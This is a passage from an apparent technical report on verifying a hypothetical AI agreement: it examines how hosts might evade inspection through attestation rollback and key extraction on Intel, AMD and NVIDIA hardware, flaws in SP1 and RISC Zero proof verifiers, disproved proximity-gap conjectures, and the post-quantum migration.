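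The proposal's weak point is proving that a particular chip is what it appears to be. Factories still make the 6502, and total production may have reached ten billion, so a host could supply a doctored chip in an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing the chip with the known circuit by X-ray microscopy, or confirming its age or origin directly. The argument from age helps only if someone can prove the age, and it adds little if the X-ray comparison works, because a simple chip made last year would pass the same test.

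The rest of the device needs the same scrutiny. The prototype relies on two newly built circuit boards, one with a commercial high-voltage module. Kütt and Glaser published the designs of both boards and say that simpler parts could replace the module.

Given the chip's limits, an AI inspection could probably use this idea only for small tasks. A one-megahertz processor could compare two hashes and light a lamp if they matched, but it could not follow the traffic between thousands of AI chips.

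### Telling an honest refusal from a pretext

An instrument's age doesn't determine whether it is weak, so a host that prefers the older one could be right. Export-grade keys were weak from the day they were introduced, because the law required it. Open Skies film was old, but its main problems were price and supply. The 6502 processor is older than any protocol that POODLE or FREAK attacked, and it may be easier to trust than its successors. Time does matter when attackers learn more or computers get faster, but the inspector then needs evidence about the attack, not just the instrument's date of manufacture.

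An honest objection should be specific enough to test. For example, a flight over the painted bars can test the claim that "this camera resolves 25 centimetres at the declared altitude". The United States gave no testable objection when it refused on 11 September 2018, and the later mention of technical experts included no specific defect. It also matters whether the party has accepted the same feature elsewhere. The United States had approved the same camera two years earlier, so any objection had to concern the new aircraft or the way the camera worked on it.

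The way a refusal ends is also evidence of its motive. A host that drops its objection after a test or a repair probably had a technical concern, while one that drops it in return for a concession on another issue was using the equipment at least partly as leverage. Karaj had elements of both, so Iran's motive can't be determined from the public record.

The most useful evidence is probably how the host behaves while the dispute lasts. A host that honestly fears spying can accept another safeguard of equal strength in the meantime, such as inspectors on site, whereas a host that wants a gap in monitoring will find reasons to refuse that as well. Take the earlier made-up case in which one host in ten is cheating and a refusal raises the probability of cheating only to about 14%. Suppose that, among hosts that refuse the new tool, 80% of cheats but only 10% of honest hosts also reject an equally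 strong substitute. A host that rejects both is then cheating with probability

(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 57%.

A host's refusal of both the new tool and the substitute would justify a closer investigation, though not yet an accusation. This holds only if the substitute is as strong as the new tool and no more intrusive, since otherwise an honest host would have good reason to refuse both.

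## Hardware attestation when outdated firmware still passes

An inspector can't tell by looking which firmware a chip is running, so the chip has to report it in a way that the machine's owner can't fake. Chip makers have built such reporting for cloud customers who want to run confidential work on someone else's servers. Their designs treat the server's owner as a possible attacker, so they resemble a treaty inspection more closely than TLS does.

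### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

The protected part of such a machine is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the owner's own software. AMD's version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, describe how attestation works in its newer form, SEV-SNP:

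1. Each chip has its own secret, burned permanently into tiny fuses. A small security processor inside the chip derives a private signing key from the secret, and AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, unchangeable code in the chip loads the security processor's firmware from a memory chip outside it and checks AMD's signature on that firmware.
3. When the customer's virtual machine starts, the firmware computes a hash of its initial contents, known as a measurement.
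4. On request, the firmware signs a report containing the measurement, details of the server and up to 512 bits of data that the virtual machine supplies.
5. The customer fetches the certificate from AMD, checks the signature and decides whether the measurement and the firmware versions are acceptable.

An inspector could send a random number to be included in those 512 bits, so the host can't pass off last month's report as new. The inspector's check for a minimum version belongs in the last step.

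Firmware with a serious flaw keeps its valid AMD signature after AMD publishes a fix, so a chip that checks only the signature will still load it. Chip makers therefore give firmware a security version number (SVN), which rises when a release closes a security hole. Releases that only add features can keep the same number. A version floor is a minimum SVN, and it works only if the host can't forge the SVN in the attestation report.

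### One signing key for the life of the chip

The host could forge attestation on AMD's first generation of Epyc server processors. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, found a flaw in how the security processor's operating system checked signatures, which let them load their own firmware. AMD had already fixed the flaw, but the chip accepted any release AMD had ever signed, so the owner of a fully patched server could reinstall the flawed one. The researchers did this, read out the private signing keys of three processors, and used them to make signatures that passed as genuine under AMD's own certificates.

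Reinstalling the fixed firmware didn't invalidate a stolen signing key. The chip derived the key from the fused secret alone, so the key stayed the same under every firmware version for the life of the processor. Anyone who had copied it could sign a report describing the newest firmware, even for a machine with no protection, and a customer couldn't distinguish that report from a genuine one.

A key from one chip also endangered other machines. Cloud operators move virtual machines between servers, and under SEV the sending server encrypts the memory for any recipient that presents a valid AMD key. An attacker with a key from any Epyc processor could pose as the recipient and read the memory of a virtual machine that had been running on a fully patched server.

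SEV already had a kind of version floor, since customers could specify the oldest version of the SEV interface they would accept. But the server's own firmware enforced that rule, and an attacker who had replaced the firmware could report any version. The inspector's own software therefore has to enforce the floor, using evidence that compromised firmware can't produce.

AMD could also have blocked the old releases by switching the chips to a different key for checking firmware. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. The switch would not have protected signing keys that attackers had already copied, and customers could not have confirmed that a particular server had switched.

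### Tying the key to the firmware version

The researchers proposed deriving the signing key from the firmware version as well as the fused secret, so that each version would have its own key. AMD adopted a similar design for SEV-SNP. It relies on the hash function SHA-384, which is practically impossible to reverse. The chip starts with a secret *s*₂₅₅ for the highest possible version and computes the secret for each lower version from the one above it:

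*s*ᵥ₋₁ = SHA-384(*s*ᵥ).

The unchangeable code gives the firmware only what it needs to derive keys for its own version and older ones. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in version 7 to copy its secret. The attacker can hash it once to get the secret for version 6 and again for version 5, but can't reverse the hash to get the secret for version 8. Once AMD has fixed the flaw in version 8, the stolen secret can be used only against customers who still accept version 7 or older.

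A real chip has several pieces of firmware, each with its own SVN, and applies the chain to each in turn, starting with the most privileged. Buhren and Krachenfels note that firmware which rolls back one of the earlier pieces can obtain a valid key that gives all the later ones the maximum version, 255. They don't consider this a vulnerability, because the earlier piece's outdated SVN still shows. But an inspector who checked only the last SVN, which covers the processor's microcode, would see the maximum version on a machine with a known security flaw. The floor therefore has to apply to every component separately.

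For compatibility, SEV-SNP also lets the server's owner report a lower version than the one installed, but never a higher one. This resembles the host that understates what its equipment can do, and the version floor is again the remedy.

The same 2021 work defeated this scheme on the processors then on sale. The researchers attacked the chip's unchangeable start-up code and got it to run their own firmware, labelled version 255. This gave them the secrets from the top of the chain, from which they could derive a valid key for every version, including versions AMD had not yet written. No version floor can exclude reports signed with those keys. An attacker needs physical access to only one chip of the right kind and can then use its keys against customers elsewhere. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to comment officially on the attack.

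Buhren and Krachenfels attribute the failure to the key's dependence on a version number in the firmware's header, not on what the firmware does. They suggest deriving the key from a hash of the firmware. Malicious firmware would then receive a secret that depended on its own code, which it couldn't use to impersonate a genuine release. However, every routine update would change the key, and newer firmware could no longer produce the older keys. Inspectors might well accept these drawbacks, since they would probably want to approve each release anyway.

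### Intel's twelve-month delay

Intel calls its repair process trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. The TCB is everything that has to work correctly for attestation to be trustworthy, including the processor, its microcode and some of Intel's software. After fixing a flaw in the TCB, Intel publishes new reference data that specifies which versions are current. A customer's verifier compares each report with this data and returns a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".

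Some machines have every fix and still don't get the best status. Intel uses "ConfigurationNeeded" for a machine with a risky setting, such as hyper-threading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. Another status, "SWHardeningNeeded", means the protected program needs its own defences, and Intel's data can't show whether it has them. An inspector would therefore also need a list of approved programs.

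"UpToDate" also depends on the age of the reference data. As Intel (2023) explains, the check shows whether a machine has the security patches required "as of a certain date". According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, customers can get the new data on the day Intel discloses a flaw if they ask for the "early" version. A verifier that asks for the "standard" version, or doesn't specify, gets it a year later:

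| Recovery | Public disclosure | In force by default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

On 1 March 2026, a verifier using the default was therefore three recoveries behind. In October 2026 it was still one behind, and would keep treating machines without the February fixes as current until February 2027. Not every recovery affects every processor. Number 21, for example, concerns only Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. But when a recovery does affect a machine, the default lets that machine pass without the fixes for at least a year, while attackers can read Intel's public notice of the flaw.

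Intel defends grace periods by arguing that declaring machines out of date immediately could cut off a large share of a service's users. The same worry kept export-grade suites on web servers. An inspector could reasonably allow less time, because a treaty would cover far fewer operators than a consumer service has users and could require them to update.

A floor can also be too strict by mistake. In the forum post *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel admitted that the "early" data for that recovery had been "over-enforcing" its requirements. The data required an update to the BIOS, the motherboard's start-up software, when a simpler microcode update should have been enough. Under a treaty, an error like this could make an honest host appear to have neglected its updates, so the host would need a way to challenge the reference data.

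### Two services that let vulnerable machines in

Even a host's owner who wants to update may have to wait, because fixes for Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect a small part of a program called an enclave, have often reached users through BIOS updates from motherboard makers. *SGX.Fail*, a survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, tracked six makers' responses to six serious flaws. A maker typically took about 52 days after a flaw became public to offer updates for half of its products. The researchers could not measure how many owners installed the updates, but suspect that many never did.

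They then broke into two commercial services that relied on SGX. The first was Secret Network, a blockchain that promised to keep its users' transactions private. Every computer that joined received a copy of the same master secret, inside an enclave. The researchers joined using a server whose processor had a publicly known flaw, extracted the master secret and could then decrypt the private data of every program on the network. They tested this only on their own transactions.

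The server passed attestation because Intel had not yet carried out the recovery for that flaw and didn't plan to finish it until March 2023, seven months after the flaw became public. Intel later moved the date up to November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for some popular servers and desktops. Secret Network could have refused vulnerable processors sooner only by keeping its own stricter list, which it did after the researchers alerted it.

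The second service was PowerDVD, the only licensed program for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC. It accepted machines even when Intel's service reported them as out of date, because its users could hardly be expected to keep updating their BIOS. The researchers used a well-known attack to take an attestation key from an unpatched machine. They then used the key to pose as a genuine enclave and obtain the keys for decrypting discs. Rejecting out-of-date machines would have stopped them, but Van Schaik and colleagues expected the company behind PowerDVD to keep accepting such machines.

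A treaty inspector could make either mistake. An inspector who simply adopts the chip maker's definition of "current" depends on the maker's timetable, as Secret Network did. An inspector who accepts outdated machines because too many hosts would otherwise fail has no effective minimum standard, even if the status reports are accurate.

Revoking stolen keys one by one is not always a good substitute for a floor. In the attestation scheme that van Schaik and colleagues studied, each revoked machine added work to every later check in its group. They calculated that an attacker who broke about 720,000 machines in one group and published their keys could make each attestation take about an hour. They put the cost at $36 million, which a state could easily afford. An inspector facing that delay would have to choose between getting very little evidence and skipping the revocation check.

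### Feeding an enclave an old policy

An inspector's own computer can store the newest version it has seen, but many enclaves can't, because they keep nothing between runs and load their data from storage that somebody else controls. In *Yesterday never dies*, Brian Esler describes how his digital wallet company, Turnkey, dealt with this problem.

Turnkey's enclaves decide whether to approve a customer's transactions. For each request, ordinary software outside the enclave fetches the customer's record, which contains the current users and rules. An enclave has signed and dated the record, so nobody can alter it. But an attacker who controls the outside software can supply an older, genuinely signed record from before the customer tightened the rules. The enclave then approves a transaction that the current rules forbid, even though all its code is up to date.

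Turnkey first configured its enclaves to reject any record above a certain age. This blocked outdated records but also current ones that hadn't changed for a while, so the company had to keep re-signing every record with a new date. Once it had tens of millions of records, most of its signing requests were for these renewals.

Turnkey then moved to a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the hashes of all the records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. Changing any record changes the top hash. An enclave now accepts an old record if a short list of hashes proves that the record belongs to a tree whose top hash has a recent date and signature. The tree has room for about 17 billion records, but a proof needs only 34 hashes. When no records change, the company has to re-sign only the top hash.

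New records take some time to enter the tree, so the enclaves also accept any record that is itself recently dated. This lets an attacker briefly keep using a record that has been replaced. If the limit were an hour, for example, and a customer changed a rule ten minutes after the previous record was signed, an attacker could use the previous record for another fifty minutes. Both limits need a clock that the attacker can't turn back.

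An AI inspection could have the same problem, though Esler doesn't discuss one. A sealed device in a host's data centre might check chips against a signed list of approved firmware. If it loaded the list from the host's disks, the host could give it last year's list, and the device would enforce an outdated minimum version even though its own software had no fault. To prevent this, the device would need a protected record of the latest list, regular contact with the inspector, or lists that expire.

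### Attestation for GPUs

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), so an AI agreement that used attestation would depend on them. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a web page about an attack on TEEs, reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA now offer server hardware with TEE features, which can cover entire virtual machines or GPUs. An NVIDIA GPU signs measurements of its firmware with a key built into the chip. A verifier compares these with the reference values for the firmware release the GPU reports.

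This comparison alone can't show that the release is recent, because an old release matches its own reference values. The customer needs a separate policy that sets minimum versions for the GPU's firmware and for its driver, the software the server uses to control the GPU. An inspector would also have to set those minimums, and raise them whenever a release turned out to be flawed.

A floor for the GPU would not cover the server's main processor, which runs the protected virtual machine that uses the GPU. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail researchers had extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors and shown that an attacker could use them to compromise NVIDIA's scheme and run AI workloads with no TEE protection. The customer would still see a passing attestation. An AI agreement would therefore have to define each mode to include the processor and its firmware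 as well as the GPU.

### When fully updated machines fail

TEE.fail is a bigger problem for inspectors than any of the rollback attacks because it doesn't need an old version. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, even with an additional AMD protection switched on. In some cases these were attestation keys from what they called "fully updated machines in trusted status".

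Another attack from 2025, WireTap, obtained attestation keys from SGX. A forum post titled *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications* quotes its discoverers as saying they had demonstrated security breaks on Secret Network and three similar services. An attack on Secret Network three years earlier had succeeded by using a processor with a known flaw, but requiring the latest firmware would not have protected the network from WireTap.

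If a host with physical access can forge reports even in the newest mode, the regime's soundness error is close to 1 no matter which older modes the inspector removes. The inspector can still exclude a whole generation of chips, but only if a sound generation exists to replace it.

SC Media reported that the chip makers Intel and AMD did not intend to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel said it did not plan to list physical attacks of this kind in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because its memory encryption offers only limited protection against people with physical access. It recommended a stronger encryption setting on some recent processors to protect against Battering RAM, a related attack that tampers with memory addressing. It also told customers to find out how the machines they rely on are physically protected.

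That position is defensible for cloud computing, where the main danger may be a rogue administrator and the operator guards the building. It would not be enough for a treaty, because the host owns the building and may attack the chips itself.

Intel can revoke individual keys once it knows that someone has stolen them. The TEE.fail researchers set up an automated service that issued forged reports signed with a genuine SGX key, and Intel updated its revocation lists in response. But Intel warned that the service's sample verification tool used a stored copy of the old list and would keep accepting the forgeries. A verifier therefore has to fetch the current list itself. Even then, revocation works only against known thefts, and a host that secretly extracted a key for its own use would have no reason to publish it.

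Version floors are still needed for flaws that an update can fix. Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel TDX and found, among other flaws, a way to leak confidential memory from the software module that runs it. Intel's February 2026 recovery addresses errors in how that module reads and writes memory. An inspector who requires the updated module excludes machines with those errors, but not machines whose owners have physically extracted keys.

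An inspector relying on attestation from chips that the host owns would therefore also have to control physical access to them. Tamper-evident seals, like those on the IAEA's cameras, could help once applied, but they would not reveal whether the host had already copied a chip's keys. The inspector would need to take charge of new chips before the host received them, and be more suspicious of chips already in the data centre.

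## Proof verifiers that accept several versions at once

Attestation fails if the host can extract a key from a chip it owns. A cryptographic proof has no such key to protect, so if the proof system works as designed, a host that owns every machine involved still can't make a false claim pass. But developers keep releasing new versions of a proof system while verifiers for older versions stay in service, so the host may be able to choose which verifier checks its proof.

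Most practical experience with this comes from Ethereum, a blockchain whose computers keep a shared record of transactions. Each computer normally re-runs every transaction to check it. The Ethereum Foundation's *Scaling Ethereum Without Compromise* describes an alternative in which one machine, the prover, runs a batch of transactions and produces a short proof that the result is correct. The others check the proof, which takes far less computation than re-running the batch. This kind of succinct proof is usually called a SNARK.

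### Why a new prover needs a new verifier

SP1, made by Succinct, and RISC Zero, made by the company of the same name, run an ordinary program on a simulated processor and prove that it ran correctly. Their developers write the processor's rules as equations. For an addition, one equation requires the output to equal the sum of the two inputs. Together, the equations are called a circuit, and the proof shows that a record of the run satisfies all of them.

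The verifier checks the proof against a compact description of the circuit, without access to that record. If the developers add a missing equation or adopt a faster method, the circuit changes, and a verifier with the old description will reject the new proofs. L2BEAT, a site that tracks Ethereum projects, notes that the last stage of a RISC Zero proof needs a setup procedure specific to its circuit. If that circuit changes, somebody has to repeat the setup and publish a verifier with the new key.

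### Four bytes that select the version

On Ethereum, a verifier is a smart contract, a program stored at a fixed address that other programs can call. Both companies run a router, which Succinct calls a gateway, so that applications don't have to change the verifier's address with every release. The application sends every proof to the router, which passes it to the right verifier.

The router uses a four-byte identifier called a selector to find the verifier. In RISC Zero's *On-Chain Verifier Upgrade and Deprecation*, the selector comes from a hash of a label and the verifier's parameters. SP1 works similarly. According to a copy of its contract documentation published by Orion Finance, the selector is the first four bytes of each proof, and the gateway maps each selector to one verifier and records whether that route is frozen.

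The router reduces version negotiation to a single message, the selector, which the prover writes. A prover gains nothing from a false selector, because the router then sends the proof to a verifier for a different circuit, which rejects it. But the prover can generate the proof with any version the router still accepts, so the router's soundness error is that of the weakest accepted version.

Routes also tend to accumulate. A developer on a project that uses SP1, fakedev9999, found that the deployed contracts rejected proofs from a newer test release of version 6. The listed steps for fixing this were to deploy a matching verifier, add a route to it and, optionally, freeze the old test version's route.

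Succinct's *Contract Addresses* lists V5.x.y and V6.1.0 as the supported versions and warns that earlier ones "may not work as expected on the gateways". An honest developer can tell from this that they should upgrade, but an inspector would need to know exactly which old proofs the gateway still accepts.

### Who can open and close a route

Only the owner of Succinct's gateway can add or freeze a route. According to Orion Finance's copy of the documentation, nobody can remove a route, so freezing is the way to take a version out of use. Succinct's policy is to add a route for each new version and freeze any route whose verifier has a problem.

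RISC Zero separates these powers more carefully. It places an emergency stop contract in front of each verifier. Once triggered, the contract permanently rejects every proof. A designated "guardian" can trigger it, and so can a "circuit breaker", which requires a proof that the system has a critical vulnerability. The router's administrator can also remove a verifier, and nobody can reassign its selector afterwards. New verifiers join the router only after a delay, so applications have time to respond if they distrust one. A RISC Zero account controlled by several key holders acts as guardian and also proposes new verifiers.

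The delay gives some protection against a forced upgrade, and the permanent stop prevents the kind of reversion that Iran attempted with Code 3.1. But the stop could itself be used for a downgrade attack, though nobody has reported one. If older routes remained open, a guardian who stopped the strongest verifier would leave only weaker ones. In an inspection regime, a host should therefore not hold the power to stop a verifier alone. The circuit breaker is harder to abuse because it requires evidence of a flaw.

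Applications can bypass these routers and call a RISC Zero verifier directly, in which case nobody can upgrade it or shut it down, even if someone discovers a flaw. The forum post *Native proof verification* describes how the Ethereum project Taiko deploys its own copies of an SP1 and a RISC Zero verifier. Boundless warns that the verifier deployed by Kailua, another project, does not yet use the emergency stop. According to L2BEAT, Polygon's own administrators ultimately hold the power to add routes on a gateway that Polygon uses. If the maker of a flawed verifier triggers an emergency stop, other copies may therefore keep running.

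### Flaws that could let false proofs through

In January 2025, Succinct disclosed three flaws in SP1, which Guibas explains in *SP1 Security Update*. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-c873-wfhp-wx5m* (15 January 2025) reports that versions before 4.0.0 lacked necessary checks. The verifier did not check a prover-supplied index that matched claims to parts of the simulated processor. At some stages it also did not check the marker for a finished run, so a prover could pass off a partial run as complete. An inspector relying on such a verifier might accept a safety test that had stopped before finishing.

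The third flaw came from Plonky3, a software library that SP1 relied on, and concerned the random numbers used to challenge the prover. The prover computes these numbers itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far. As the security firm OtterSec (2026) explains, if the hash leaves out a value, the prover can choose that value after learning the challenge.

Suppose the true values are 3 and 2, and the verifier checks only the combination 3 + 2*r*, where *r* is the challenge. If *r* is 4, the total is 11. A prover who already knows *r* can claim 7 and 1 instead, because 7 + 1 × 4 is also 11. If the prover had to commit to 7 and 1 before learning *r*, the false values would pass only if *r* were 4. Logjam exploited a similar omission, a signature that didn't cover the cipher suite.

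OtterSec found this class of error in six proof systems. An inspector who asks a host for proofs from two different systems can multiply their soundness errors only if the systems fail independently. If both contain the same mistake, the product will understate the chance of accepting a false claim.

Succinct froze the affected routes on Ethereum's main networks, but Guibas doesn't say when, so the time from discovery to shutdown is unknown. Succinct's own proving service continued to support versions 2 and 3 until 15 February. The index error did not affect the on-chain verifiers, and the missing completeness check affected them only for proofs that used a feature called deferred proofs.

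The researchers who reported the completeness flaw disagreed with Succinct about how serious it was. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes two security bugs that together allowed false proofs. Guibas accepts one as a bug but argues that the other arises only if a developer writes an unsafe program, which is the developer's responsibility. That position is reasonable for a company whose customers want their own programs to be safe, but in an inspection the host might deliberately write an unsafe program, so the inspector would have to review the program as well as the proof system.

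One user, Avail, told the news site Blockworks that it had not been at risk because it relied on Succinct's own prover, which outsiders could not use freely (*Succinct's SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security*). An inspector could not rely on this protection, because the host would normally be the prover.

RISC Zero's most serious flaw of the year was a missing equation in versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2. Christoph Hochrainer found it on 15 May 2025, according to Tkachov in *Circuit Breaker*. For instructions with two inputs, a dishonest prover could make the circuit treat both inputs as the same number. For example, the remainder of 7 divided by 5 is 2, but the prover could change both inputs to 5 and the verifier would accept a remainder of 0.

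By the time RISC Zero published its advisory, it had used the emergency stop on the affected verifiers. OSV's *GHSA-g3qg-6746-3mg9* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, dates publication to 20 June, so the stop came at most 36 days after the discovery. Applications using the official router did not have to change anything, while others had to update their contracts, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-52484 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw. RISC Zero again stopped the affected verifiers before it disclosed, on 5 August, division circuit errors that affected versions below 2.2 (GCVE's *GHSA-F6RC-24X4-PPXP*, 2025). By comparison, Intel's default setting keeps accepting machines without a fix for a year after disclosure.

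A flaw disclosed in October 2025 was outside the proof system. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61588* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, explains that when a program asked for input, the prover running it could send a crafted reply that overwrote the program's memory and made it execute other code. The verifier would then correctly confirm that the approved program had run, even though the prover had taken control of it.

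To fix the flaw, applications had to rebuild their programs with the corrected code and replace the identifiers that told the verifier which programs to accept, as GitLab's advisory instructs. Closing a route doesn't fix this kind of flaw. An inspector who raised the minimum verifier version but kept last year's list of approved programs would still accept the vulnerable ones.

In April 2026, OSV's *GHSA-63x8-x938-vx33* (2026) described a flaw in SP1 version 6 that let a dishonest prover build a proof from a component that the ordinary verifier would have rejected. The flaw affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2, and 6.1.0 fixed it. A rule requiring the newest version would have excluded version 5 and admitted the flawed version 6.

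OSV's severity rating for the June 2025 RISC Zero flaw marks exploitation as "unreported", and Guibas mentions no misuse of the SP1 flaws. This is fairly weak evidence that nobody exploited them, because the verifier accepts a successful forgery just as it accepts a valid proof. On a public blockchain, somebody could re-run the transactions and notice a false result. An inspector who accepted a proof about private data could not do this. Relying on general severity scores is also dangerous. OSV gives the June flaw only 2.7 out of 10, although Tkachov calls it a complete compromise of the system's soundness.

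### Proven and conjectured security

Even when the software has no flaws, the soundness of many of these systems depends on settings that nobody has proved safe. The relevant mathematics concerns Reed–Solomon codes, which add redundancy to data so that errors are easy to detect. The encoder treats *k* numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at *n* points, where *n* > *k*. The list of values is a codeword, and ρ = *k*/*n* is the code's rate. With *k* = 2 and *n* = 4, for example, each codeword is four points on a straight line. Two different lines meet in at most one place, so their codewords differ in at least three of the four positions.

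A prover encodes its record of the computation in this way, and the verifier reads the result at a few random positions, called queries. If the prover has cheated, its list of values should be far from every codeword, and the queries are likely to expose this. The designers choose a distance δ, the fraction of positions in which a list may differ from the nearest codeword before the test should reject it. A list further away than δ survives one query with probability of at most 1 − δ, and it survives *t* queries with probability of at most

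(1 − δ)^*t*,

if other sources of error are ignored. A larger δ therefore needs fewer queries, which makes proofs shorter and quicker to check. But the test is known to work only up to a certain δ. Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, explains that designers have proofs for smaller values, while for larger ones many projects assumed that the test was secure.

The proven region extends to the Johnson bound, where δ is about 1 − √ρ. The conjecture extended it almost to the absolute limit of 1 − ρ, known as capacity. At a rate of 1/2, the difference is large:

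| Basis for the setting | Distance δ | Error after 100 queries | Queries for an error of 2^-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 0.5 | 2^-100 | 100 |
| Proof (Johnson bound) | about 0.29 | about 2^-50 | about 200 |

An error of 2^-50, about one in 10^15, is too large here because the prover computes its own challenges by hashing and can try variations in private until one passes. At a billion attempts per second, 2^50 attempts would take about 13 days, while 2^100 would take about 40 trillion years. The proven figure is the best guarantee available without the conjecture, but it is only an upper limit, and no proof shows that a dishonest prover could succeed that often.

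### The conjecture fails near its limit

In November 2025, several research groups showed that the conjecture was false for some settings it covered. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved three versions that had supported the security and efficiency of widely used methods, including FRI and WHIR. SP1 used a method based on FRI, but it doesn't follow that its particular settings were unsafe.

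The conjecture matters because a verifier saves work by testing many lists at once. Given two lists, *u* and *v*, the verifier picks a random number *z* and tests only the combination *u* + *zv*. This is safe if the combinations have a "proximity gap", meaning that either all of them are close to codewords or almost none are. A prover with a bad list would then need an extremely lucky *z* to pass.

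The following April, *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gave a simple counterexample for a common family of these codes. The counterexample is a set of combinations that are not all close to the code but include far more close ones than the conjecture allowed. Each close combination corresponds to a lucky *z*. If η is the distance between δ and the capacity limit, the number of lucky values in this construction grows exponentially with 1/η, so settings nearer the limit are riskier.

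These results rule out only part of the region between the Johnson bound and capacity. Crites and Stewart proposed weaker conjectures that avoid the known counterexamples. They also proved that a proof of these conjectures, with a small enough error, would settle similar questions in list decoding, the study of how many errors a message can suffer before a receiver can no longer narrow it down to a short list of candidates. Those questions are also unsolved, so a quick proof seems unlikely. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys what remains open, and a July 2026 update added a new estimate of concrete attacks.

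The amount of security lost depends on what designers are now willing to assume. Cryptographers measure security in bits, where *b* bits means that a forgery should take about 2^*b* attempts. Mohnblatt calculates that moving to the nearest settings not yet disproved makes proofs up to 2–3% larger, which implies that a system keeping its old settings loses only about two or three bits in every hundred. Moving to proven settings roughly doubles proof size and checking time but hardly affects proving time.

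In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, written for the Ethereum Foundation, Kadianakis (2025) gave a more pessimistic illustration, warning that "what was advertised as 100 bits might actually be 80". He did not show how he reached that figure, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He wanted guarantees that no later result could overturn, because each failed conjecture removes some security and someone who could forge these proofs on Ethereum could create money from nothing.

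The Foundation therefore set targets for teams building proof systems for Ethereum. They were to enter their designs in a common security calculator by the end of February 2026, reach 100 bits of proven security by the end of May and reach 128 bits by the end of the year. Proofs could be at most 600 KiB for the May target and 300 KiB for the final one, so teams could not simply add queries to raise security. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) later moved the final deadline to early December and asked each team for a written argument that its whole system was sound, because components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination.

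The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (August 2026) still described deployed systems as aiming for 128 bits of security but fully reaching that level only if the conjectures hold. It launched a public contest in which AI agents try to raise the proven bound for one such problem, with software checking every step of each proof. Another possible remedy is to change the code. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves that a related family of codes has proximity gaps almost up to capacity. A proof system that adopted this family would need a new verifier and would have to retire the old one.

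### Losing a justification without a bug

Consider a verifier that used 100 queries at a rate of 1/2 in October 2025, with correct code that has not changed since. In October, its designers could cite the conjecture to support an error of 2^-100. A month later, they had to choose between the proven 2^-50 and a revised conjecture. RISC Zero's circuit breaker would not respond to this kind of change, because nobody has produced a forged proof. A check for missing security updates would also find nothing wrong.

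This could cause a dispute in an AI agreement that used such proofs, although none of this work discusses one. The inspector could argue that the mode no longer meets the agreed soundness error, and the host could truthfully reply that nobody knows how to cheat it. To avoid this, the parties could set the version floor in bits of proven security from the start. The extra overhead would probably matter less to them than to Ethereum, because an inspector might receive a few proofs each month, while Ethereum has to send one across its whole network every few seconds.

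Proofs already in the inspector's archive are harder to deal with, because nobody can add queries to a finished proof. A proof made with 100 queries will always have the lower proven security. The host could make a new proof of the same claim, but only if it had kept the original data and could still run the program. An agreement that relies on old proofs would therefore have to require hosts to keep the data and the ability to run the program.

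## Retiring algorithms on a timetable: the post-quantum migration

Public-key cryptography secures the signatures, attestations and connections in a verification regime. The conjecture behind many proof systems failed without warning, but users of public-key cryptography already know which algorithms a quantum computer would break, and governments have set dates for retiring them. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist or whether the replacements will last.

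### What a quantum computer would break

Shor's algorithm, run on a large enough quantum computer, would factor the numbers used in RSA and compute the discrete logarithms that Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography depend on being hard to find. It factors a number by finding how often a sequence of remainders repeats. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half that period gives 49, and the numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively. An ordinary computer can't find the period for a 2048-bit number in a reasonable time, but a quantum computer could process all the powers together and make the wrong answers cancel out.

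*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacements NIST has approved. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA is for signatures. Both depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't find short distances efficiently. A second signature scheme, SLH-DSA, depends only on hash functions. Quantum computers threaten hash functions and ordinary ciphers much less, and NIST expects to keep those with at least 128 bits of security.

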